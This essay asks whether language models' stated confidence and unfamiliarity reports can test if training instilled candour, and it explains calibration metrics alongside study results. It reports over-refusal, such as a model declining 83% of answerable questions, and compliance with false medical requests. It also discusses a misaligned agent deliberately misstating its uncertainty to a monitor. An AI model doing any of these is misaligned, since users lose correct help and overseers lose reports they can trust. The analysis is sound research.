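# Asking language models how sure they are and whether an input is unfamiliar, as a test of their training

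## What is being tested when a model is asked about its own uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can also comment on that answer, for example "I am about 80% sure" or "I don't recognise this name". Such a comment is a self-report, meaning a statement a model makes about itself when asked. A self-report given as a probability, or as a phrase like "fairly certain", is the model's stated confidence. Self-reports are very easy to collect. Anyone who can type a question can get one, whereas studying a model's internal workings takes access to its files, special tools and a lot of work.

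Self-reports might also serve as a test of training. Developers reward and correct a model so that it behaves in certain ways, such as being candid about its limits, and then need to know whether this worked. They can ask the model how sure it is and whether an input resembles anything in its training, and then check the replies. The literature has no settled name for using these two questions together as a check on training. Researchers who study stated probabilities write about "verbalized confidence", and those who study unfamiliar inputs write about "out-of-distribution detection".

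### How training shapes a model, and what it leaves unknown

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The resulting model can continue a medical article or a forum argument, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions helpfully or to admit ignorance.

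Next, developers usually train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of good answers written by people. The writer may know things the model doesn't, so a demonstration can teach the model to answer confidently when it knows little. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for made-up answers, cites earlier work in which teaching models new facts at this stage encouraged them to make things up.

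People then give feedback by comparing two answers to the same question, and developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer. Another AI model can make the comparison instead, following written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a program confirms are correct, without relying on opinions.

Developers also train for a chosen personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) call this character training and describe it as a critical part of what companies do after pretraining, though academics had hardly studied it. They gave three openly available models 11 personas, from humorous to malevolent. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and write that the document plays a crucial role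 in training.

All the training after pretraining in this outline is behavioural shaping, which changes what a model does by rewarding, correcting or demonstrating outputs, without specifying the model's internal workings. A developer can see that the outputs improve, but many different internal workings could produce the same improvement, and the training score does not distinguish between them.

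Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a case from the video game CoinRun. An AI agent had to jump over walls and dodge enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and headed for the right-hand wall, still jumping and dodging capably, because it had learned to go right.

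Drug names carry standard endings, so a name ending in "-cillin" is probably an antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of 653 real drug names with nonsense syllables and measured how the probability of the correct definition changed. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, relied mainly on the whole name for 115 drugs and mainly on the ending for 120. It picked the right definition for about three-quarters of the drugs in each group, so accuracy alone would not show a developer whether the model knew a drug or guessed from its last syllables.

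Mo and colleagues copied activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text) from one run into another and watched the answer change, to find where the guessing happened. Internal transparency is knowledge of what a model computes that comes from its activations and weights rather than its statements. Asking a model about itself is an attempt to do without that knowledge, but what the model says may not match what it computes. The same researchers took 70 names on which the models relied on the ending and asked for an explanation with each answer. OLMo chose the definition matching the ending 56 times and mentioned the ending in three of those explanations.

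Developers do not claim to know how training will turn out. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* that training models is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

### Right, familiar, or well trained

Suppose someone asks a model about three drugs. Ampicillin is a common antibiotic. Seliciclib, an obscure experimental cancer drug, represents the rare case. Dimicillin does not exist; Mo and colleagues invented the name by combining a nonsense stem with a real ending. Asking the model how sure it is could help a developer learn three things that people tend to confuse: whether the answer is right, whether the input is familiar (roughly, whether the model's training text contained things like it), and whether training produced the intended disposition, which here is a habit of admitting ignorance.

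A model can get a familiar question wrong. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, which is consistent with its training text but out of date. A model can also be right about something unfamiliar, such as when it correctly calls a rare "-cillin" drug an antibiotic even though the drug never appeared in its training text.

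A name can also be familiar to a model without referring to anything real. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg discusses bixonimania, a disease she invented as a test. A joke-filled fake paper on it appeared on March 15, 2024. By April 13, according to KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as an intriguing and relatively rare condition. Once an invented disease is on the web, it may enter a model's training data or search results. The model could then accurately report that the name is familiar, but that wouldn't help a patient.

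Disposition is different again, since a model can have the relevant knowledge and not act on it. The models in *When helpfulness backfires* could match drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly, but they still went along with illogical requests for false information based on those same pairs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so in 50 cases out of 50. These models are old, but Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found something similar in a newer one, Gemma-4-12B. A single direction in the model's activations tracked how familiar a name was. Pushing the activations one way along it raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing them the other way cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Brzezinka interprets this as a separation between familiarity and the policy that turns it into declining to answer. If so, a developer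 who sees a confident reply about dimicillin cannot tell from the reply whether the model's sense of familiarity or its policy has failed.

### What a good reporter would say about three drugs

The table shows how three imaginary models might reply when asked what each drug is, how sure they are, and whether they know the name. The percentages are only illustrations.

| Model | Ampicillin (common) | Seliciclib (rare) | Dimicillin (invented) |
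|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | An antibiotic. 98% sure, familiar name. | Probably a cancer drug, going by the ending. 60% sure, barely familiar. | Not a name I know. The ending suggests an antibiotic, but it may not exist. |
| Overconfident | An antibiotic. 98% sure, familiar name. | A proven breast cancer treatment. 95% sure, familiar name. | An antibiotic for bacterial infections. 95% sure, familiar name. |
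| Blanket-hedging | Perhaps an antibiotic. 50% sure, might not know it. | Perhaps a cancer drug. 50% sure, might not know it. | Perhaps an antibiotic. 50% sure, might not know it. |

The blanket-hedging model's reports are as useless as the overconfident model's, because they hardly change with the drug. Someone who reads only its reply about dimicillin, and not the rest of the row, would think the model modest.

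Real models show both faults. OLMo's answer about seliciclib included targets, trials and evidence of benefit that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib". Mo and colleagues also looked at free-text answers from three models, including only those that treated the name as a real drug, and counted how many expressed any uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 5.0% of such answers about real drugs and 1.8% about invented drugs with real endings. The figures were 28.3% and 27.1% for OLMo, and 41.9% and 33.6% for Meditron3, a medical model. If anything, the models hedged more often about the real drugs. Nobody had asked them for their confidence, so the count measures only the uncertainty they expressed unprompted.

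A model can err by declining too many questions. Bang and colleagues asked models questions answerable from Wikipedia, which they assumed the models had trained on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly declined 83% of them and got nearly half of the rest wrong. GPT-4o declined 4% and answered 53% of all the questions correctly. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

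A fair test therefore needs real names alongside invented ones. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on fabricated species names and let them answer "NA". Individual models made up classifications for anywhere from 0.5% to 92% of the names, but a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on those names. Small changes in the prompt can also make a model more cautious in general. When Mo and colleagues had models reason before answering, the models accepted fewer invented drugs but also rejected a few more real ones.

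### The argument for the test

Laid out in steps, the case for asking runs as follows.

1. Developers aim to train candour about uncertainty. At least one developer has put this in writing. Anthropic wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty, and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary, lists "calibrated" among them, meaning that confidence should match how often the model is right. Whether the rest of training pulls the same way depends on how each stage changes what a model says about its confidence.

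2. A model with this candour would give reports that track its errors and its unfamiliarity. The model must carry usable information about both, and that information must reach its words. For errors, the question is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. For unfamiliarity, it is whether models can flag strange inputs when asked, and there the direct evidence is thin.

3. People can check the reports against outcomes. Anyone can look up ampicillin, though judging a stated 80% takes many answers and a scoring method, which raises the question of when stated confidence counts as a good signal. Familiarity is harder to check, because someone has to know the training text. Mo and colleagues could search OLMo's and found that 37 of the 653 drug names never appeared in it, while 28 appeared at least a million times. Most developers do not publish theirs, and it takes some work even to say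 what it means for an input to be unlike the training data.

4. So good reports are evidence that the shaping worked. This depends on whether a report comes from the model's own internal state or from cues that an outsider could use just as well, and on how far asking can replace looking inside.

The last step runs backwards along the second. That candour produces good reports does not mean that good reports come only from candour. What matters is the ratio

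P(good reports | shaping worked) / P(good reports | shaping failed).

Good reports give a developer almost no evidence of general candour if a model without it would be about as likely to produce them. A model might hedge on the invented drug name "dimicillin" because the name looks odd, or because its developers trained it to hedge only on invented drug names. In either case, the model would pass a test built from such names without being candid in general. Bad reports don't prove that a model lacks candour either, since a candid model may lack the information it needs to report accurately.

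### Why caution in unfamiliar situations is a safety matter

An AI system's mistakes can do more harm when it acts by itself than when someone checks its output, such as a pharmacist reading a wrong answer about an invented antibiotic. Plaut, who works at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, reasons that developers would not normally release a system that behaved badly in training, so bad behaviour after release probably comes from some difference between the two settings, called a distribution shift. For instance, networks that learned to spot pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare to be noticed in training and harm that arises when several individually safe systems interact.

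Plaut proposes that a system should recognise when a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain, ask for help, and do something safe, perhaps nothing, until help comes. He sees problems with the alternatives. The world keeps changing, so developers can't count on having trained the system for every situation. Some lessons are ambiguous, so they can't count on the system always extending them correctly either. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only seen tidy counters has no way to work out whether breaking a vase is bad. Constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may react too slowly.

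If one untried action leads to lasting reward and another to lasting ruin, a learner working by trial and error cannot find out which is which without risking ruin. Plaut and his coauthors proved that an agent can do better if it can ask a mentor for help. Both its total shortfall against the mentor's performance and its number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps, so both rates fall towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

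The experiments support his claim. In CoinRun, some elaborate detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, possibly because a small coin in a new place is too slight a change. Results with language models were more encouraging. Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsing, with instructions on when to quit. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut admits that the gain may have come from the mention of safety rather than the option to quit.

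Plaut also considers the objection that matters most for self-reports, which is that an agent with the wrong goals might misstate its uncertainty on purpose. He agrees that it probably would, but he intends caution as part of training, not as a monitor for catching misbehaviour after release. During training, the agent is kept unsure of its true objective so that it has a reason to ask. This answer does not cover a developer who uses self-reports to check whether training worked, because that developer is using them as a monitor.

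## When a stated confidence counts as a good signal

A developer who uses a model's reports as a monitor needs many answers and a scoring method to tell good reports from bad ones. Researchers have several such methods, and different methods can rank the same two models differently.

### Ten answers from two models

Suppose two models answer ten questions and each gets six right. Model A gives a confidence of 60% for every answer. Model B gives 95% for six answers, five of them correct, and 70% for the other four, one of them correct.

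A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Model B is overconfident because the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 83% of the time, and those it gives with 70% confidence are right 25% of the time.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Model A has none, so its confidence reports don't help find its errors. Someone with time to check only four answers could check the four that Model B gave at 70% and find three of its four errors. With Model A, they would have to pick four answers at random and would find 1.6 errors on average.

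| Score | What it measures | Best value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Calibration | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | Discrimination | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | Both together | 0 | 0.24 | 0.248 |

To calculate ECE, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

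ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For Model B this is 0.6 × |0.83 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.70|, or 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is a simpler way to understand it. As Kumaran explains in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

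AUROC = P(correct answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Model B's confidence is higher for the correct answer in 15 pairs, tied in eight and lower in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 4) / 24, or about 0.79. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would be the same if Model B's confidences had been 51% and 50% instead of 95% and 70%.

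The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Model A's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B's is slightly worse, mostly because, before averaging, its one wrong answer at 95% adds 0.9025 and each wrong answer at 70% adds 0.49. Model A therefore scores better even though its reports are useless for finding errors.

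Model B's fault is much easier to repair, though. If a developer replaced every 95% with 83% and every 70% with 25%, Model B's ECE would fall to 0 and its Brier score to 0.158, while its AUROC would stay at 0.79. In practice, the developer would have to learn these corrections from other answers. Relabelling can't help Model A, because it gave all ten answers the same 60%, and any replacement would also be the same for all ten.

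### Why the Brier score favours honest reports

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a model believes its answer is correct with probability p and reports q, its expected score is

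p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so any report other than the honest one makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, its expected value would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. Whenever p is above one half, this falls as q rises, so a model that was 60% sure would score best by saying 100%. The choice of rule therefore matters a lot when developers use one as a training reward.

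### What ECE can hide

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Model A shows. A model can get a perfect ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, whatever its actual confidence in each one.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this trick. They gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a random difficulty and ten answers, which were less likely to be correct for harder questions. A method that always reported 50% had an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. Another method reported only how easy each question was and ignored the answers. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, which would look excellent. In the same way, a language model could earn good scores by recognising that questions about obscure drugs are hard, even if it could not tell whether its own answer about seliciclib was right.

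Grouping answers by confidence can also hide errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines ECE on exact confidence values, comparing each value with the accuracy of the answers that received it. In a real test, too few answers may share a value, so researchers pool neighbouring values into bins, where opposite errors can cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the confidences are 35% and half are 65%. If half the answers at each value are correct, each stated confidence is off by 15 points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its measured error is zero.

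ECE also depends on the number of bins, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites several earlier studies of its sensitivity to such choices. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, whereas other researchers use 15 bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable.

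Small tests inflate expected calibration error (ECE). A perfectly calibrated model with 60% confidence in each of ten answers will get exactly six right only about a quarter of the time. ECE counts any gap between confidence and accuracy as error, whether accuracy is too high or too low, so the model's average ECE over many such tests would be about 0.12. With 1,000 answers per test, it would be about 0.012. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports large measured calibration errors even for a simulated image classifier that was perfectly calibrated.

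### Matching the facts or matching the model

Calibration compares a report with the facts. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed comparing it with the model's own uncertainty instead, and called the agreement faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A reply's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap, across its claims, between decisiveness and internal confidence. Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think a claim is from its wording alone. To estimate internal confidence, Yona and her colleagues asked the model the same question 20 more times and measured the share of new answers that did not contradict the claim. If a reader would think a claim is 80% likely and half of the new answers contradict it, its faithfulness is 1 − |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.7. *MetaFaith*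 (2025) uses the same formula.

A model's stated confidence can be faithful to its own state without being calibrated. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. It might give the same false answer all 20 times and state it with complete certainty, which would be perfectly faithful but wrong. Heavy hedging would fit the facts better but misrepresent the model's state.

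Calibration can also hold without faithfulness. Suppose Model A gives the same answer every time to five of its questions and a different answer almost every time to the other five. Its internal confidence is then near 100% on the first five and near zero on the rest, but its stated confidence is still 60% on all ten. Its ECE is 0 even though none of its stated confidences match its internal confidence.

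Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness as a goal partly because calibration may be too demanding. A model that can't tell its true claims from its false ones would have to hedge them all equally to be calibrated, as Model A does, but it can in principle always access its own uncertainty. This is a good argument about what developers can fairly expect of a model. A patient asking about a drug still needs calibration, because a false answer is no safer when the model's stated confidence matches its own uncertainty.

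Faithfulness is a better test of a model's candour than calibration, since a candid model with bad information would fail a calibration test. But faithfulness is harder to measure, because repeated sampling shows how consistently a model answers, which is only an indirect measure of what it computes. For example, a model that had learned one stock reply would look certain.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

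A model that gives a 50% chance of heads on a fair coin toss has given the best answer, but one that gives a 50% chance that Lake Vänern is in Sweden lacks a fact. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses the lake to explain the difference. The sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so doubt about the next word comes from missing knowledge and is called epistemic uncertainty. "Vänern is" has many reasonable continuations, so doubt about the next word is aleatoric, meaning that it is inherent in the question and no amount of training would remove it. Yona and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, so the descriptions are a safer guide than the terms.

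The appropriate reply also depends on why the model is uncertain, which a percentage alone would not show. If a model is asked when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, it can resolve the ambiguity by saying which premiere it means. If it doesn't know when an airline first served a meal, it can only give its best guess and admit that it is unsure.

Repeated sampling can also hide a model's confidence. A model that understands composite numbers (whole numbers that are the product of two smaller ones) could name a different one each time it was asked, without being unsure. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with pointing out a related problem: a model that picked numbers from 1 to 100 at random would name a composite about three times in four, so it would appear to know the answer.

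Ahdritz and colleagues separated the two kinds of doubt by comparing a small model with a much larger one. Where the small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was confident, they attributed the doubt to missing knowledge. They admit that the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge. A test of candour can more simply use questions with one settled answer, as Yona and colleagues tried to do. This removes doubt about the question itself, though low stated confidence could still reflect a habit of caution.

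### Four ways to ask

The most direct method is to ask the model for a number, which can be used as it is in all three scores. But models tend to use very few of the numbers available, and answers given the same number can't be ranked against each other. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a standard set of film-review sentences, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. In one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on over 98% of the questions.

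Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer values by weighting the digits by their token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. This method requires access to those probabilities, which many providers don't show, and the result is no longer simply what the model said.

People normally express doubt with phrases such as "probably", and a model can work them into an ordinary answer. But to score them, someone has to decide what probability each phrase stands for. A model might use the phrases consistently even if it doesn't mean by them what we do. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models by calculating the average internal confidence behind each phrase, again from repeated sampling. For GPT-5, averages from one dataset differed from the confidence behind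 new answers by 0.11 when the questions came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when they came from another. The confidence that "probably" stands for may therefore change with the subject, for example between questions about drugs and questions about films.

The ranking of the phrases looked more stable, but much of that stability came from including sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation between datasets for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can take a hedging phrase as a sign of doubt, but not as a good measure of how much doubt there is.

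Another method is to have the model label its own answer true or false. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with the answer it had proposed, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability it gave to (A), which they called P(True). This gives a finely graded score, but anyone without access to token probabilities sees only the chosen letter. Their models, which are now old, tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%.

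P(True) concerns whether an answer is right, which is a fact about the world. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before seeing any particular answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. Predicting this probability, called P(IK) for "I know", is closer to answering a question about the model itself. The researchers acknowledge that a model could instead learn how hard questions are in general, the shortcut that did so well in Xia and colleagues' simulation.

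Finally, a developer can let the model decline a question or delegate it to a person or another system. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, worked out when a model should decline. If it gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, then answering with confidence c earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average. The model should therefore answer only when c is at least λ / (1 + λ).

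With a penalty of 4, the threshold for answering is 80%. Model B would answer the six questions it rated at 95% and decline the rest, scoring 5 − 4 = 1 point. It would score −10 if it answered everything. Model A would decline all ten and score 0, so Model B does better here because of its discrimination. With a penalty of 10, the threshold rises to 91%, and Model B would still answer the same six questions but score −5. If it had reported its true accuracy of 83% on those questions, it would have declined them and scored 0, so overconfidence does harm when someone acts on the stated confidence.

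Real models did not follow the rule. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence on a set of very hard questions, and all ten models scored better. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where declining every question scores 0. The stated confidence was therefore informative enough to improve the models' decisions, even though the models had not used it.

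Kumaran had models answer questions and state their confidence, and later asked them whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with AUROC gaps of up to 0.26. He concludes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand behind an answer more than its estimate of being right. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a model can hold back the answers it is least confident about and still fail to hold back more of them when mistakes become more serious.

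A model's choice to answer, decline or delegate shows what it will do, which matters most when it acts without supervision. But the choice depends on the model's habits and how it handles the stakes, as well as on its confidence. In Brzezinka's experiments, changing a model's activations made it decline questions about well-known names, so a refusal doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge. Delegating, which Wang and Kumaran did not test (they tested only declining), is harder to interpret because a sensible model would also consider how reliable the helper is.

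### Stability under rewording

A model could do well on every score above and still change its reports when someone rephrases the request. Suppose a Model C also gets six of ten answers right. It says 80% on five answers, four of them correct, and 40% on the other five, two of them correct, so its ECE is 0. The developer then asks for "certainty" instead of "confidence". Two correct answers and one wrong one drop from 80% to 40%, while two other correct answers and another wrong one rise from 40% to 80%. Six of the ten reports have moved by 40 points, but the ECE, AUROC and Brier score don't change because they describe the whole set of answers. The shift still matters to users, who usually care about a single answer.

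Xia and colleagues tested this with seven versions of the request, which changed the scale, the key word or the list of phrases offered. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, stated confidences ranging from 5% to 95% for the same answer about a children's television series. Of the five ways of estimating confidence they compared, stated confidence was the most sensitive to changes in the prompt, though it was generally steadier in the larger models.

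Model A would pass any test of steadiness alone, so Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes when the answer does. On a biology question whose correct answer was the ovary, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 90% for that answer however it was written, and 95% for a wrong answer, the fallopian tube.

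## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

In an influential early study from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured the calibration of Anthropic's models using token probabilities rather than stated confidence. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, such as whether the first president of the United States was (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington or (C) Michael Jackson, and read the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

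The result depended on the question format. The models had to see the options first, because otherwise they would split the probability among different ways of writing the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. Comparing a few named options is apparently easier than judging whether any of them is right.

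The same models also judged their own open-ended answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, using the P(True) method. With worked examples, these judgements were well calibrated. On each task, the answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were more accurate than its answers overall. The judgements improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question. Adding more worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the examples seem to have taught the models more about using the scale than about spotting wrong answers.

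Most users can't see token probabilities, so researchers have also asked models to state their confidence. Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models for their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. According to Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Tian and colleagues found these stated probabilities better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Miao Xiong, Zhiyuan Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated. They also found that agreement among repeated answers was a better guide than stated confidence.

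### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Overconfidence has persisted in later models, but it varies a lot with the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered their analysis plan and list the few points where they departed from it. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the results for the six sets by number of questions gives about 81% and 72% instead, so the levels depend on how one averages, but the gap is nine points either way.

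The table gives results for three of the models. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, followed by the average stated confidence.

| Questions | GPT-4o | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 97 / 92 | 98 / 83 | 97 / 92 |
| Reading passages from the SAT, a US college entrance test | 93 / 79 | 98 / 76 | 99 / 83 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85 / 93 | 86 / 83 | 84 / 92 |
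| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school entrance test | 36 / 86 | 97 / 82 | 45 / 71 |
| Judging a supplied answer | 52 / 76 | 52 / 54 | 52 / 96 |

On the science trivia and the reading passages, every model except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was underconfident. On the logic puzzles, four models solved at least 95%, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45% and still stated average confidences of 64% to 90%. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.05 on the science trivia and 0.50 on the puzzles, so it makes little sense to quote a model's calibration figure without saying what the questions were.

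The last row covers answers that the models had not written. Michael and colleagues showed them a question, a short passage and an answer, told them that the answer was their own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Nearly half of the answers were deliberately false, yet Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% on average, compared with 60% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This is a bad result for anyone hoping to have a model check work it believes it has done.

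The researchers left out any reply they could not convert into a score, including 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They call those 54 replies promising but had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

### Guessing when people will die

Easy and hard questions usually differ in subject as well as difficulty. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a set of 808 questions about life expectancy. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. A sensible guess for an 80-year-old man will very probably be within 20 years, but nobody can expect to predict a newborn's age at death to within a year.

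The answers have no single outcome to check, and they don't need one. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the probability q(i) that a person who has reached age i dies at that age. For a guess g and a radius r, the true probability of success is the sum, over all the ages in the range, of the chance of reaching that age and then dying:

P(success) = sum from i = g − r to g + r of S(i) × q(i)

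Here S(i) is the chance that someone who has reached the starting age lives to age i, the product of the yearly chances of survival up to then. Suppose, with made-up risks, that an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying at 80, then 7% at 81 and 8% at 82. A guess of 81 with a radius of one year succeeds with probability 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08, or about 20%, so a calibrated model would state 20%. Researchers can check that figure from a single answer here, whereas in most tests they need many answers.

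When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With 20 years of leeway, their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models.

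| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups made almost equally good guesses but differed in how confident they said they were. The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, stated about 80% confidence on average and hardly adjusted it for difficulty, so when a question became ten points harder, its overconfidence grew by ten points. The overconfidence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, grew by about half a point.

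Some of this advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' explanations and look for figures taken from the tables. Claude found strong evidence of such figures in half of o3's answers and about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that remembers the tables can calculate its confidence from them without judging its own uncertainty.

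But memory can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never showed such evidence, and their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than that of any chat model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups of models differ in other ways, such as size. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that stated 96% confidence in answers that were right about half the time, also counts as a reasoning model.

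### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the same pattern in people in 1977, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as an explanation, which is simpler than supposing that people are overconfident on hard questions because they want to look clever, and that models copy them. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through an imperfect impression of how hard the question is. On average, the hardest questions will therefore seem easier than they are, and the easiest will seem harder.

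A model can show the effect even when it is perfectly calibrated overall. Model A, from the earlier example, stated 60% for ten answers and got six right. Suppose it got all five easy questions right but only one of the five hard ones. It was then underconfident by 40 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 40 on the hard ones, with an ECE of 0 over all ten. Its stated confidence didn't separate hard questions from easy ones. That failure is harder to excuse on LifeEval, because each question states the radius, and a radius of one year is clearly harder than one of 20.

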